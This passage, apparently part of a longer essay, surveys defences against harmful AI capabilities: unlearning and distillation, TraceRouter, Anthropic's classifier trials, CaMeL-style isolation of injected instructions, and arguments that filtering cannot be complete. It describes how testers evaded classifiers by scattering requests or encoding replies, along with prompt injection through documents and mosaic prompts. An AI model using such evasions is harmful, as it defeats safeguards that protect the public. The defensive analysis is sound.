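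The small effect probably has at least two causes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 already knew about security. The skill also overlaps with ordinary programming, since finding an exploitable flaw, much like fixing a bug, requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it can fail and testing the idea. Training a third version from scratch, without security material at any stage, would show how much of the skill comes from general programming. If most of it does, a developer could remove it only by making the model worse at programming.

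Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. The company reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Removing the material lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to below it, so the removal helped by this standard, even though it left most of the ability in place.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Developers who have already trained a model on everything can use distillation to try to pass on only the part they want. Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate an existing "teacher". It worked well in Kodama and colleagues' experiments, but their networks were tiny. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried it on language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

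Lee and colleagues began with a model of 100 million parameters that knew English and Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. To test how well perfect unlearning of outputs would work, they trained a second model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy its outputs on both English and Korean text. The copy's outputs became almost identical to those of the English-only model, but when both were trained on Korean, the copy learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did, which showed that matching outputs had left the old knowledge in the bilingual model's weights. Experiments that tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction gave the same result.

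Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted subject, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the full model and used the result as the teacher. Students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data. Poor teachers produced less robust students. In the arithmetic test, the teacher made with RMU had 62% accuracy on the tasks to keep and 6.8% on those to remove. The teacher made with a method that maximizes the model's uncertainty on unwanted material had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted retraining better.

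A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that is in the teacher's weights but never appears in those outputs. However, the outputs include the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which can reveal much more than its most likely answer, so a teacher that only seems to have forgotten something may still pass it on.

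Training a new model is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. If $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student's starting weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The value of $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ made the student harder to retrain, but the student also took more computing power to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

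The results were weaker on a more realistic target, hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Distillation made this knowledge harder to restore but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

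The settings may also have been too weak. In this test, $\alpha$ was 0.25 and $\beta$ was 0, so the damage shrank every weight by a quarter. That removes no information by itself, because dividing the weights by 0.75 restores the teacher. Any removal had to come from the short retraining that followed.

### Following a concept through the activations

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, try to block a whole path through a model instead of single neurons. They argue that a harmful concept spreads across many layers, so switching off a few neurons in one place lets it through elsewhere. Their method has four steps:

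1. They find the layer where words that express the concept first draw unusual attention to the nouns they describe.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on that layer, select the features that respond most specifically to the concept, and identify the neurons behind them.
3. They set those neurons to zero and measure how much each neuron in later layers changes.
4. While the model runs, they weaken the later neurons with the highest scores and leave the others alone.

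The table shows the share of attempts that the method blocked in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, for each test, the share blocked by the best earlier method that Shi and colleagues list.

| Test | Unmodified model | Best earlier method | TraceRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 82.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Violence, I2P prompts | 59.9% | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 16.9% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
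| Nudity, P4D | 1.3% | 57.4% | 74.8% |

The CLIP score for ordinary images barely fell, from 31.34 to 31.27, but a quarter of the P4D prompts still worked. In language models, TraceRouter raised the average share of blocked attacks from 63.2% to 99.6% for Llama 3 and from 6.6% to 98.8% for Mistral. An earlier method, HumorReject, reached 98.8% and 96.6% without tracing paths, so good results on these attacks don't require path-level blocking.

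The way TraceRouter scores later neurons leaves a gap. The score of a neuron is

$$\text{score} = f \times \mu \times \Delta,$$

where $f$ is how often the neuron is active in the intact model, $\mu$ is its average strength when active, and $\Delta$ is how much it changes after step 3. A neuron that is active on 40% of prompts with an average strength of 2, and changes by 0.5, scores 0.4. A backup that is silent in the intact model scores 0, however strongly it responds once the main neurons are gone. Prakash and colleagues found dormant features of this kind behind refusal, and the method would miss them by design. It would also miss a route that starts somewhere other than the neurons found in step 2.

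Repeating the search with the first block in place would find some of these backups, as Punzo and colleagues did when they deleted connections and searched again. A harder trial would repeat Cui and colleagues' optimiser test with the block in place. Even a complete path block, like an external filter, would protect only a hosted model.

### Classifiers on every exchange

A company that hosts its own model can check every prompt and reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of this defence at Anthropic. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules for which content to allow and which to block.

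*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so the input classifier did not detect it. They also had the model reply in code words whose meaning was clear only from the prompt, so the output classifier did not flag the reply. The second weakness resembles the XOR case in that the content is split between prompt and reply.

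Such tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined both techniques, and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the conversation before it. They then reduced the computation the system needs. In the final version, a linear classifier monitors the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious cases, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

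Paid testers attacked each version, looking for a method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million queries | Relative computing cost |
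|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final version that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Nobody in the paid programme found such an attack on the version with two exchange classifiers either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A paid programme can therefore miss attacks that a more determined group would find.

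The trend in the table is encouraging, but the numbers of attacks are small. If the final version had been as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 attacks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and some questions also changed between versions, and the classifiers guarded different models.

The final version seems unlikely to disrupt many ordinary users. When Anthropic ran it on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 50 in 100,000. But real attempts to build weapons are presumably rare. If one exchange in 100,000 were such an attempt, at least 49 of those 50 flags would fall on people with legitimate questions. Many of these people may be scientists, because the linear classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

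### Keeping documents from giving instructions

Classifiers screen for harmful content, but an instruction hidden in an email may seem ordinary. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, arranges the system so that text from outside can't change which actions the assistant takes, rather than trying to recognise such instructions.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a design in which one language model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and extracts the values the program needs. This second model can't call tools or send instructions to the planner. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its origin and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

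Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a confidential report to the address given in some meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, so an instruction in them to delete files has no effect. But the notes could still contain a false address, in which case a correct plan would send the report to the wrong person. The labels are meant to prevent this by letting a policy block sending to anyone who isn't on the report's list of permitted readers.

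The policy would also block a genuine new colleague until someone updated the list. A company also has to write suitable policies for every tool. Some useful requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", conflict with the design itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that the planner writes in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, the error reveals something about the secret.

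Two further routes stay open even if the separation works perfectly. The second model can still produce a false summary, as in the earlier scenario where a marketing email led an assistant to leave out an urgent message. The false summary is a bad value, but it involves no forbidden tool call. The design also treats user requests as trusted, so it doesn't protect against someone who asks for harmful actions directly.

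### Complete mediation

These trials pursue, in different ways, a goal that computer security calls complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it as a principle of secure design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

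An operating system can come close to this for files. Programs can open a file only through the kernel, the system's core, so the kernel is a cut between programs and the disk. Each file also has a name and a list of permitted users, so the kernel can control access without interpreting the file's contents.

CaMeL applies complete mediation fairly directly, since every tool call goes through the interpreter and carries labels that software can check. Concepts carry no such labels, so a classifier may check every word a model writes and still miss a concept expressed in a code or an unfamiliar language. Complete mediation of a concept therefore requires a check on every route, and each check must recognise the concept in every form.

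For AI systems, the principle leads to five requirements:

1. The developer has a list of the routes by which the concept or capability could reach an output or an action.
2. There is a block on each route, or on a cut that they share.
3. Testers have tried every route with all the blocks switched on.
4. They test again whenever the developer adds a tool, an encoder or another source of input.
5. The developer has measured how much useful ability the blocks cost.

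For a hosted assistant that should not help with weapons, the first three might look like this:

| Route | Possible block | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Filtered training data; exchange classifier | The same questions in several wordings and languages |
| A request in a picture or recording | A classifier that reads that kind of input | The same requests as text, with and without a blank attachment |
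| Facts in a retrieved document | A classifier that reads the document with the request and reply | Documents with the answer, on the same topic, and unrelated |
| Instructions in a document | Separation of data from instructions | Documents with only the instruction |
| Harmful tool calls | A policy check before each call | Recording the calls as well as the written replies |
| Further training, if the company sells it | Checks on the training data and on the retrained model | Retraining on some facts and testing on others |

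The first requirement is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete. The list must also include combinations of routes. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest models withstood attackers who only retrained them or only supplied documents, but failed when an attacker did both. The six routes in the table can be used in 63 combinations, counting each route alone, and a seventh would roughly double that to 127. Developers can test only some of these combinations, and it makes sense to start with routes that supply what another block removes.

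Intervening at a point that all the routes share reduces this work. Everything a hosted chatbot tells a user passes through its output, so a classifier there covers every input route in the table for harmful text. It doesn't cover actions the chatbot takes through tools.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted. Most content filters instead allow whatever they don't recognise as prohibited. A bank's assistant limited to ten approved actions could follow the stricter rule, but a general chatbot can't, because nobody could list all the acceptable answers in advance.

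### How much a second filter adds

The benefit of a second filter depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% get through ($0.05 \times 0.05$). If they miss exactly the same requests, 5% get through and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their mistakes, the share is

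$$0.0025 + 0.0475\,\rho.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the share, to 0.73%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

Mistakes can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are plain, and each filter misses 1% of those. The other 5% are disguised, and each filter misses 81% of them. Each filter then misses 5% overall, as before. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, about 3.3% of requests get past both, 13 times the figure for fully independent filters. An attacker who knows this will send only disguised requests, and about 66% of those will get through.

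Combining filters that use different information helps stop attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored the same attacks. The scores from the linear classifier, which reads the guarded model's activations, differed more from a separate language model's scores than two separate language models' scores differed from each other. Combining the linear classifier with a separate language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models did.

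The way a developer connects filters also affects how many attacks get through. To save computing power, some systems run a second filter only when the first flags something, and block the exchange only if both flag it. An attacker then needs to get past just one of them. If each filter independently misses 5% of attacks, the combined system misses 9.75%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by making the first filter very sensitive. It can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

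### What a clean test record proves

Finding no failures in testing doesn't prove that there are none. If a system fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 tests and a failure rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%. So 300 tests without a failure rule out rates well above 1% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1% or less. Lowering this limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

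The limit applies separately to each route. If testers divide the 300 tests evenly among five routes, each route gets 60, and finding no failures in 60 tests is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5% on that route. Similar tests also provide less evidence. If testers try 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 tests may amount to little more than 30 independent ones, and the limit is then closer to 10%.

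The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will send, whereas attackers look for the requests most likely to work. Human testers who search for weaknesses, as in Anthropic's trials, provide better evidence about attackers than a fixed list of prompts does, but their results don't give a failure rate for any particular group of users.

### The argument that filtering can't be complete

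Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can block a forbidden meaning in every form. They rely partly on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter that had to recognise every harmful program would face this problem. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but Glukhov and colleagues note that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

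A second argument applies even to short texts. Suppose a user and a model share a secret code, and the model encodes its answer. With a suitable code, a harmful answer can look like any other text of the same length, so a filter that checks only the output can't distinguish harmless text from an encoded harmful answer. If the filter must block every text that could carry a forbidden meaning under some code, it has to block everything or nothing.

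This proof is sound, but it applies to a filter that sees only the output. The user has to tell the model which code to use, and an exchange classifier can check that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the instruction may itself be a program, whose effect the filter could determine only by running it. The proof also assumes that the model can apply the code without errors. Claude Opus 4's losses on science questions show that disguise can reduce accuracy, though a model that can run programs may apply a code perfectly.

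Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, which doesn't depend on codes, is that a user can split a forbidden task into individually harmless parts, request each in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. They call this a mosaic prompt and give ransomware as an example. Ransomware locks someone's files until they pay, but it consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, such as encrypting a file. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't block the whole task without also blocking innocent requests for its parts.

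They conclude that filtering can't guarantee safety unless the developer severely restricts what the model does. They recommend treating this as a security problem and using measures such as access controls and user monitoring to reduce a risk that nobody can eliminate.

### When raising the cost is enough

An incomplete defence can still be worthwhile if it makes an attack take more effort than the result is worth. The mosaic attack already requires skill, because the user has to know how to divide the task, recognise whether each answer is right and assemble the parts. Someone with that much skill may gain little from the model, and those who would gain most are the least able to carry out the attack. The attack requires less skill if a model will also explain how to divide the task, which Glukhov and colleagues consider possible.

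Splitting a task also gives the developer more chances to notice. If a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each of ten requests, independently, all ten go unnoticed only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). To benefit, the developer has to link requests from the same person, which reduces users' privacy and fails against someone who spreads the requests over several accounts or developers.

A task that needs ten parts gives the defender one advantage, because blocking a single part is enough to stop it. The best part to block has few innocent uses and is hard to find elsewhere. Ransomware may have no such part, since ordinary software uses the same functions. A procedure that depends on one obscure laboratory technique might have one, and filtering that technique out of the training data would do less damage than filtering out a whole field.

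Attacks also have to be difficult for every attacker, not just the first. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system took a tester 30 hours to discover, but someone who received the finished method could use it immediately. A company that hosts its model can retrain its classifiers once it learns of the attack, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of the cost of training data has the same weakness, because once one person collects and publishes such a dataset, everyone else can use it for free.
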